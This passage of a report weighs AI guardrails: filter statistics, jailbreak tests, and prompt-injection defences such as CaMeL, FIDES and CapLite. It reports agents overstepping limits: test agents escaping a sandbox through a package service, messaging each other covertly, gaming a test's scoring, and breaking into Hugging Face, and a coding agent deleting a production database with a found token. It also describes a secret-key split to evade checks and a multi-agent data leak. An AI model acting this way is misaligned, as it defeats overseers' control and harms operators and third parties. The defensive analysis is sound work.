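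Developers also change their systems without announcing it. A researcher who repeats a test a month later may be attacking a different model, a different filter, or both, and can't tell which change affected the result. Developers measure different things, too. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic reported results for several settings, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one part of the system, and gave a robustness score instead of a rate of successful attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) adds that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer distinguish a strong defence from a slightly weaker one.

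A defence can also score well on blocking attacks while preventing the agent from doing most of its work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a detection tool that discards any document it flags as suspicious. In one test, it blocked slightly more attacks than a rival method, but the agent it protected finished only 16 per cent of its users' real tasks. A test that measured only blocked attacks would rank this tool above the rival.

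Independent testing solves part of the problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* applies the same chemical and biological misuse tests to 54 models and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Single attempts at chemical misuse succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Astra was better defended against those attacks. The figures are less informative about persistent attackers, since the tracker found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

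Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they argue that the worst case has barely improved because most models still produce harmful answers under attack. The title of their paper is fair if progress means being able to rule attacks out, but it seems too strong if making an attack 40 times harder counts as progress, as it should for many operators.

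### What a clean test establishes

The law firm could conclude from 3,000 clean messages that fewer than one in a thousand broke its policy. The same calculation works for any number of independent trials, *n*. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, *p*, is the one that gives a clean result a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

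The tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a filter fails no more than once in a million times, and about three billion to show that it fails no more than once in a billion. At one trial a second, the first test would take five weeks and the second 95 years. Many computers could share the work, but a single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester would then need 4.7 million trials in total to support the claim of one in a million.

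The same rule shows how little a small test can prove. No attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 3/129, or 2.3 per cent.

The tester also has to notice every failure. If a model judges the answers and misses one harmful answer in five, three million trials with no detected failures support a bound of only one in 800,000. To do better, the company has to measure how often its judge is wrong by having people check a large sample.

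Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, Help Net Security reports. One produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but the larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

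The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few attacks that worked. Such repetition would also make a statistical test misleading. If 3,000 test attacks consist of 30 attacks in 100 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the tester has run only 30 independent trials. If the filter blocks them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would give. A vendor's claim that its filter survived thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how different the attacks were.

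### Attackers choose their inputs

Even three million independent trials would not give the same assurance against an attacker. The bound applies to the average failure rate over the kind of inputs the tester sampled, while an attacker searches for inputs that make the filter fail. If a filter fails on one input in a billion, the tester will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

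An attacker doesn't have to search at random, either. A padlock with four numbered dials has 10,000 combinations, so a tester who tries 1,000 different ones at random has a 90 per cent chance of not opening it. But if each dial clicks softly at the right number, a thief who listens can solve the dials one at a time, trying at most 40 positions. The tester's estimate is correct for random guesses but doesn't apply to the thief. Someone attacking a filter can learn from failures in a similar way, by comparing the requests the system blocks with those it answers.

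As a defence, the Waterloo researchers trained agents to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but attackers who kept revising their attempts, for around 250 tries, succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks. In 2025, other researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

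A company can get a more relevant bound by counting each skilled attacker as one trial, as in the test of the pharmacy chain's chatbot. If all 405 people whom Anthropic invited had tried hard and failed, the rule would give an upper bound of 3/405, meaning that no more than about one in 135 similar attackers should succeed with similar effort. Sharma and colleagues don't make this claim, and it would be risky because the participants could learn from each other, they put in different amounts of work, and they may not have resembled a well-funded criminal group.

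Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version between the earlier classifiers and the final design. In about 569,000 attempts, participants in the reward programme found no jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. More expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's result was therefore evidence about attackers like its participants, but poor evidence about more expert ones.

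### When a higher attack cost is enough

A filter can be useful even if it can be beaten. Suppose a drug company gives 300 chemists a private model with a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. Each chemist logs in under their own name, and a security team investigates alerts. Very few of the chemists will want to beat the filter. One who does may need a long time, judging by the 30 hours it took to find the serious weakness in Anthropic's new system. At the average pace of that test, the chemist would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. Even if only one in 100 triggered an alert, the security team would receive 34 alerts under that chemist's name.

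In this setting, making the attack take 40 times as much effort could be as good as preventing it, but only if the chemist has nowhere else to practise. If the developer sells the same model and filter to the public, the chemist can look for a weakness at home, under another name, and make only one attempt at work. The company should therefore ask its supplier who else can use the filter before it counts on catching him.

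The same filter would be inadequate if the construction company's agent could send $50 million to any account, and the company would need the monitor for such a payment. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 30 hours of expert work costs $6,000. Even if the developer made the filter 40 times harder to beat, the attack would cost $240,000, and a criminal would still profit by more than $49 million. Learning from the first successful attack would also come too late for the company, because the money would already be gone.

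Public chatbots pose another difficulty because many people can use a jailbreak that one person finds. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and publishes it, the next thousand users may need only a few minutes each. Spread across those users, the expert's time comes to about 25 seconds each. A quick repair limits the damage, but only if the developer learns of the jailbreak, and an attacker who wants to keep using it won't publish it. If the model's weights are open, a repair may not be possible.

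If the chatbot could help somebody make a weapon that kills thousands, a single successful attack might be too many. No exact rule for dangerous knowledge is available, so the developer has to restrict access, leave out the capability or accept the remaining risk. Because there are so few alternatives, developers have good reason to keep improving filters, but the filters may still be inadequate.

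The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for strong filters on the most capable models. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to reproduce, so somebody will eventually offer them without good safeguards. Until then, filters can keep most attackers from using those capabilities while defenders use the same models to prepare. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". A software company would benefit from it only by finding and repairing flaws in its products before criminals have equally good tools.

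## What enforcement outside the model costs, and when it fails

When filters are too weak, an operator can accept that somebody will fool the model and use code outside it to limit the damage. The construction company's payment monitor does this for a single action. Researchers have extended the idea to everything an agent does, so that an instruction hidden in an email can't redirect it. Their systems stop nearly all the attacks in published tests, but the protected agents usually finish fewer tasks, and the protection fails if the systems' assumptions are wrong.

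### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a clerk at the construction company types "Pay the cement supplier's latest invoice."

1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account number in the register and makes the payment.
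2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. CaMeL's designers call this model "quarantined".
4. The interpreter stores the amount with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from the amount inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule, a small Python function that checks the details of the call and their labels, then allows or denies it.

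If a criminal hides a line in the invoice telling the agent to email him the company's prices, the planning model never receives that line, and the program has no step that sends email. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong amount.

Separating the two models is not enough, because a wrong value can still do harm. If the planning model had written a program that took the account number from the invoice, the criminal could have supplied his own. The labels make it possible to block any payment whose account number came from an email, whichever program the planning model writes. The company's payment monitor would still have to check the amount.

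CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan or supply a value that the rules reserve for trusted sources. A summary can still be inaccurate, and the clerk's request may have been dishonest.

CaMeL also applies its rules to one tool call at a time, just before the call runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of analysis. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and has the planning model repair any violations. To keep the check manageable, the extension treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

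### FIDES and simpler designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, in which the planning model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last. When a tool returns something less trustworthy than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but from then on FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and uses code to block actions such as payments.

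Suppose a manager asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and book the meeting if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer about the emails to "yes" or "no", and the operator can allow the agent to act on that answer because it is unlikely to carry an instruction. A stranger could still cause a false "yes" and get a pointless meeting added to the calendar. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their main tests.

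FIDES assumes that the user, the tool descriptions and the agent's configuration are trustworthy. To protect secrets, it tracks data that the agent copies, but it deliberately doesn't track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance even from an empty message.

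An operator with a narrow task may not need either system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend limiting what an agent can do so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger any action with harmful consequences, and they describe six designs for doing this.

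| Design | Restriction | What hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the wording of a message the agent was going to send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
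| Two models | One model plans and another reads | Corrupt a value that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the wording of a message the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

The designs near the top of the table are simple to build but suit few jobs. For example, an action selector could direct a supplier to the web page for checking a payment date, but it couldn't negotiate a late delivery.

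### Tasks the protected agent doesn't finish

Researchers usually measure how much these systems reduce an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
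|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without rules and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 50 per cent. When the researchers added attacks, 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES, after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

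Some of the lost tasks failed because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Other tasks were lost because the rules block them, and a more capable model won't recover these. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a defence against prompt injection has to forbid.

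CaMeL lost more usefulness in later tests than in its original evaluation, where *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, about half as many as with its rules off.

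Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which can "endorse" untrusted data, meaning that its program explicitly declares the data trustworthy. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with rules and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but can't pay the genuine bill either, because labels record where a bill came from and can't show whether the company owes the money.

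The analysis also suggests a simpler first step, which is to fix the agent's plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the honest task would never include, so a fixed plan should be enough to stop it. This can still fail if the plan leaves the choice of tools open. In two runs of CaMeL without its rules, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker could then use the file to choose among them.

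CaMeL reduces task completion most for small models, because they have trouble writing the program it requires. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 models with published weights, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. Without protection, the agents completed 59 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 20 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 25 per cent of the tasks. One model failed to produce a working program in 68 per cent of its runs.

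Whether a rival defence is preferable to CaMeL can depend on how much damage a successful attack could do. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against an undefended agent, 7.5 per cent against one protected by PromptArmor and 2.5 per cent against one protected by CaMeL. The agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5 per cent with CaMeL. PromptArmor would be the sensible choice for an assistant that sorts the construction company's email. Neither defence's attack success rate would reassure a company whose agent could send $50 million to any account.

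Tasks on a computer screen are harder still, since the planning model can't predict what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

Checks in code don't always cause these losses. The simple checks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* didn't reduce task completion, and they let an agent act on what it had read as long as the action itself was permitted. Most of CaMeL's loss in usefulness probably comes from keeping the planning model away from untrusted text. An operator should therefore find out whether a few rules on the dangerous actions would be enough before separating planning from reading throughout.

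### Computation, rules and approvals

CaMeL also uses more computation, because two models work on each task and the planning model may have to rewrite a faulty program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo's median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent using GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues' small models used about 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it.

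The extra tokens are usually the smaller expense. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, using an extra 66,000 tokens for each of the construction company's million emails would cost about $66,000 a year. If the rules also cut the share of emails the agent could handle from 75 to 37.5 per cent, clerks would have to deal with another 375,000, which would take 12,500 hours at two minutes each.

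Somebody also has to write the rules and decide which data to trust. Costa and colleagues avoided the hardest part of this in their tests by marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the construction company has no list of future attacks. If the company marks too little as untrusted, an attacker can use the data it missed, and if it marks too much, the agent can hardly act.

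An operator needs to know whether the agent's own model wrote the rules, because such rules can let attacks through and also block too much. Xu and colleagues tested three defences that use model-written rules, and attacks succeeded 676, 435 and 214 times out of 13,935. The rules in the first defence, Progent, were also too strict, and blocked between 25 and 77 per cent of the changes the agents tried to make during attacks. Larger models didn't write safer rules. Within one family of models, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3.0 per cent with the smallest to 14.2 per cent with the largest, because the larger models were more likely to follow hidden instructions.

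Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before it reads any data, the model lists every action that would change something. Code then permits an action only if the details that determine whom or what it affects, such as the recipient and the amount, appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and CapLite used 17,000 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent. It still completed only 28 per cent of ordinary tasks, and it doesn't control the wording of messages.

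When CapLite finds a necessary detail only in a document, it asks the user to confirm it. Nobody answered in the tests, so each of these tasks counted as a failure. These tasks made up 8 to 12 per cent of the failures, or roughly 6 to 9 per cent of all tasks. An office that gave the agent 200 tasks a day would get about 12 to 17 questions, which one person could consider properly. If the agent asked before every action, the same person might get several hundred questions.

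People who face that many requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue". Both warnings are plausible, but neither paper measures how quickly attention declines or how many bad actions get through. An operator can measure both by inserting false requests, as the clinic could with its pharmacist. The labels may also help, because the request could include the relevant fact. A clerk is more likely to stop a payment if the screen shows that the account number came from an email and isn't in the register.

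### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its labels following the data everywhere. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. When a secret determines whether the program changes a value, CaMeL labels the value as secret only if the program changes it. An attacker who can influence the program could learn the secret from an unchanged value, a kind of leak computer scientists described in the 1970s. The second gap is in the ordinary code that reruns a program after a failure. A secret can determine whether a rule blocks the program, so someone who can watch repeated attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time.

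The gap is larger when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional rules, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent asked the second for information on the applicants, summarised it, and told the third to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents correctly treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the first agent included the summary in its message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

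Each agent worked as designed, so testing them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the labels attached. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own, and never with this change. The protected systems completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

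### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, also began with a false assumption about a boundary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do.

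OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox and intended to keep the agents off the internet. The agents needed to install ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI assumed the service would do only that, but it had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents used those flaws to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for one another.

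Anderson's three requirements help explain the failure. The package service had become part of the mechanism that kept the agents isolated, even though it was a general-purpose product from another company. OpenAI's technical report describes how the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, the one route OpenAI had left open, which the rule against direct connections didn't cover.

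OpenAI also assumed that its staff would recognise a breach and act on it. One team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but it was 19 July before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the breach.

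The test encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the right answer but believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. The program OpenAI was using did not do this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

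Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised channel. Within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. The investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do, though six days is a short time to check an event of that size.

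Other incidents involved narrower assumptions. ITWeb reports that an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on GitHub after splitting it into pieces to evade security controls. A check that looks for a whole key works only if the key is sent in one piece, and Glukhov and colleagues had warned in 2023 that harmless-looking pieces can be combined into something forbidden. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms.

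### Did a guarantee fail?

The Hugging Face breach could be read as evidence that guarantees fail against capable models. OpenAI has skilled security staff and had tried to isolate its agents, yet the agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws. On this reading, a construction company has little chance of containing such agents if OpenAI couldn't.

The other reading is that OpenAI never had a guarantee. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that its network controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that it was "entirely unnecessary" to give the sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores material from elsewhere. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings,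 after earlier tests, that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

The second reading is more accurate. A guarantee requires stating the assumptions and checking them, and OpenAI hadn't established that the package service could only deliver packages. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand and removed the connection, but agents would then have been stuck whenever they needed a package nobody had predicted.

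Removing the package service would still have left the sandbox as the boundary, and on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Any software boundary may have unknown flaws, and more capable models are more likely to find them. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones with published weights, to reach comparable abilities soon.

The danger is smaller in most deployments. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, let them run their own code and given them enormous amounts of computation. The construction company's agent can only read emails, send replies and request payments, so it has far fewer ways to look for a flaw. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged its agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it made that judgement after the event, and detecting the behaviour would not have guaranteed that the isolation held. The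 construction company should still list every program its agent can reach and work out what the agent could do with each one if it took control.

### Moving the boundary below the agent's software

Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips that run AI models, responded to the incidents in September 2026 with its Open Agent Safety Platform. IT-Online reports the company's claims. A program called OpenShell runs outside both the model and the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, and limits what an agent can do. A second part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor that handles the computer's data traffic. Nvidia says that neither agents nor attackers can see Sentry, and that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area.

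Putting the monitor on separate hardware would help meet Anderson's first requirement, because an agent that took over the main computer would still not control the processor that monitors it. IT-Online cites no independent test of this, and Nvidia sells the processor. Separate hardware also doesn't help anyone write the rules. If Sentry had monitored OpenAI's sandboxes under a rule that allowed traffic to the package service, it would still have needed a fallible detector to identify which of that traffic was an attack. For the construction company, the processor could block a connection to an unknown bank, but it would need the purchase orders to detect an overpayment.

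### Practising how to stop an agent

Any boundary may fail, so an operator also needs to be able to stop an agent that has crossed it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass, and should test them together because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

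The check on access matters more than the agent's reply, because an agent may announce that it has stopped while a payment it scheduled an hour earlier is still waiting to go out. The construction company could run a drill halfway through a batch of test payments, after its agent has passed some of the work to a second agent. Staff would cancel both agents' credentials, then search the bank's records for later payment attempts. They should also look for scheduled jobs, copied passwords and messages that another agent could pick up.

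A successful drill shows that staff can stop the agents they know about, using the routes they tested. Stopping agents doesn't recover money that has already left, so the company would still need the payment monitor. OpenAI's experience suggests that a drill should continue through the restart, because its staff cleared the agents' message board when they rebuilt the package service, but agents soon created another. It also suggests that a drill should begin with an ambiguous alert and leave the people on duty to decide whether to stop the agents, because on 27 June the staff on duty saw an alert and decided to let the test continue.

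## Applying the criteria to five deployments

An operator can draw on all four approaches by asking five questions in order.

1. What is the worst credible loss, and can anyone undo it?
2. Who could cause that loss on purpose, and could it happen without them?
3. What can the model reach?
4. Can a machine check the policy that would prevent the loss?
5. Do the assumptions behind the enforcement hold in this installation?

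This order combines the approaches described so far, and no standard or agency prescribes it. The closest official advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, who tell operators to classify each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The first three questions are for deciding whether a setting needs a guarantee, and the last two are for deciding whether one is possible. The question about loss comes first because an operator can estimate the loss before choosing a model or identifying attackers. The questions about need come before those about feasibility because an operator who starts with what code can check may end up protecting only what is easy to protect.

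After the third question, the operator can decide how often it could tolerate the loss. If the operator cannot realistically show that filters keep the loss below that rate, the setting needs a guarantee. The people who would suffer the loss may want a lower rate than the operator does, and the law may require a safeguard whatever the operator thinks.

| | A guarantee is available | No guarantee is available |
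|---|---|---|
| **The setting needs one** | Enforce the policy | Remove the capability, restrict access or do not deploy |
| **The setting does not need one** | Enforce the policy if that is cheap, otherwise filter and watch | Filter and watch |

An operator should apply the table to one policy at a time, because a single product can have policies in several cells. The law firm's assistant, for example, had one rule that code could enforce and another that it could not.

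### A public general-purpose chatbot

In its simplest form, a chatbot like ChatGPT answers questions from anyone and has no tools. Its policy might be "Do not give an answer that would probably cause serious harm to someone who followed it."

The worst credible loss is a death, perhaps of a user who followed bad medical advice. This could easily happen without an attacker. But the chatbot can't act by itself, so somebody has to read and follow its answer, and many people will notice a mistake or check with someone else first.

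Suppose the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, one in a million is dangerous, and one in 10,000 of the dangerous answers leads to a serious injury. These invented figures would mean 100 dangerous answers a day and one serious injury every 100 days. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot, since web searches and friends also give dangerous advice. The company could test the assumed rate of dangerous answers by having experts review a few million answers, but the injury rate would be much harder to measure.

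Code can't check this policy, because nobody can list the rules in advance for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. Researchers don't even agree on what it means to protect privacy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* describes one benchmark in which an agent should ask permission every time it shares a user's private information, and another in which it should judge whether the social setting is suitable.

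The company should therefore filter and monitor ordinary answers. It should also enforce the rules that code can easily check, such as keeping one user's saved conversations out of another user's session.

A safety engineer might object that one injury every 100 days is too many and that the rate will rise with the number of users. A security specialist would worry less, because the chatbot has no tools for an attacker to misuse. A frontier developer would ask whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, and a lawyer would find that answering general questions isn't on the EU's high-risk list. The engineer's objection is the most useful here. The company should write separate policies for the subjects in which a wrong answer is most likely to kill, and answer the five questions again for each.

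The company should also start again if it gives the chatbot tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A chatbot that can make bookings can therefore harm someone who has never used it, without anyone reading its answer first. Code in the booking system can prevent this by letting the agent change only its own user's bookings. This rule takes little work to add, so the company should enforce it even if losing a place on a waiting list usually does little harm.

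### A mental-health support chatbot

In November 2025, a committee of experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration on chatbots that provide therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members considered a hypothetical patient with major depression who had refused therapy but was willing to try software. A doctor would prescribe a chatbot built on a language model, and the patient would use it alone at home.

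The chatbot's policy might be "Never encourage self-harm, and direct anyone at risk of it to human help." The worst loss is the patient's death. This could happen without an outsider's involvement if the chatbot misread a message, or if the patient jailbroke it by pressing it to agree that life isn't worth living. The chatbot can do harm without tools because it is talking to somebody who may be in crisis while nobody else is awake.

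The setting needs a guarantee, but code can't recognise every message that suggests a risk of suicide or every reply that would make things worse. The operator therefore has to remove the capability, restrict access or not deploy the chatbot. The operator could remove the capability by limiting the model to replies that clinicians have written, as in the crisis helpline example.

The committee's suggestions mostly concern restrictions and human help. A clinician should examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to look for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use. The clinician and patient should also agree on a plan in case the patient gets worse. The developer could add a one-tap button that connects the patient to emergency help. Code can guarantee that only patients with a prescription log in and that the button appears on every screen, but not that a patient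 in crisis will press it.

Refusing to deploy the chatbot could also harm the imaginary patient, who might then get no therapy at all. The committee expected such devices to bring therapy to people earlier, especially in rural areas with few therapists. Prescription therefore seems better than a ban, provided that good trials show that patients do better with the chatbot than without it. The committee wanted the analysis of those trials to count false negatives, which would include cases where the chatbot missed a patient in danger.

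The Food and Drug Administration reasons in a similar way, since it can approve a device whose benefits outweigh its risks. But Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that by the date of the meeting the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices in other fields and none for mental health. An engineer who required strong assurance against every fatal failure would probably never approve one. The security tests would raise little concern, because the chatbot reads no text from strangers and sends nothing out. A capability threshold for weapons is irrelevant to the risk that the chatbot harms a patient because it is not capable enough to understand her.

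The answer can change without any change to the software. The Food and Drug Administration asked the committee what would happen if the manufacturer sold the chatbot without a prescription and let it diagnose depression itself. The members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. Suppose 10,000 patients have a prescription, one in 100 has a crisis each year, and the chatbot misses 5 per cent of the crises, or five a year. With a million users and the same invented rates, it would miss 500. The benefits would grow too, so the number of missed crises isn't enough to decide the answer. But no clinician would have examined these users or made a plan with them, so the operator would have lost the restrictions that justified deploying the chatbot.

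The agency then asked about prescribing the chatbot to depressed children. Law360 reports that the committee sat in silence until its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that Bhatt opened the meeting by explaining that it would not focus on widely available AI tools. But a depressed person can type the same messages into a public chatbot without seeing a doctor. The company that runs the chatbot therefore needs a policy on self-harm too, and can't rely on a prescription to restrict access. It could end open-ended conversation at the first sign of a crisis and show a helpline number, but the filter it would need to detect that sign would be fallible. If the company keeps the chatbot open to everyone, it accepts a risk that it should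 avoid according to the table.

### A coding agent with access to a production database

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*).

The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area used for testing, when a login credential didn't match. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

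To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Nobody at PocketOS knew that it also gave full control over their account at Railway, which hosted the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that one call could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation.

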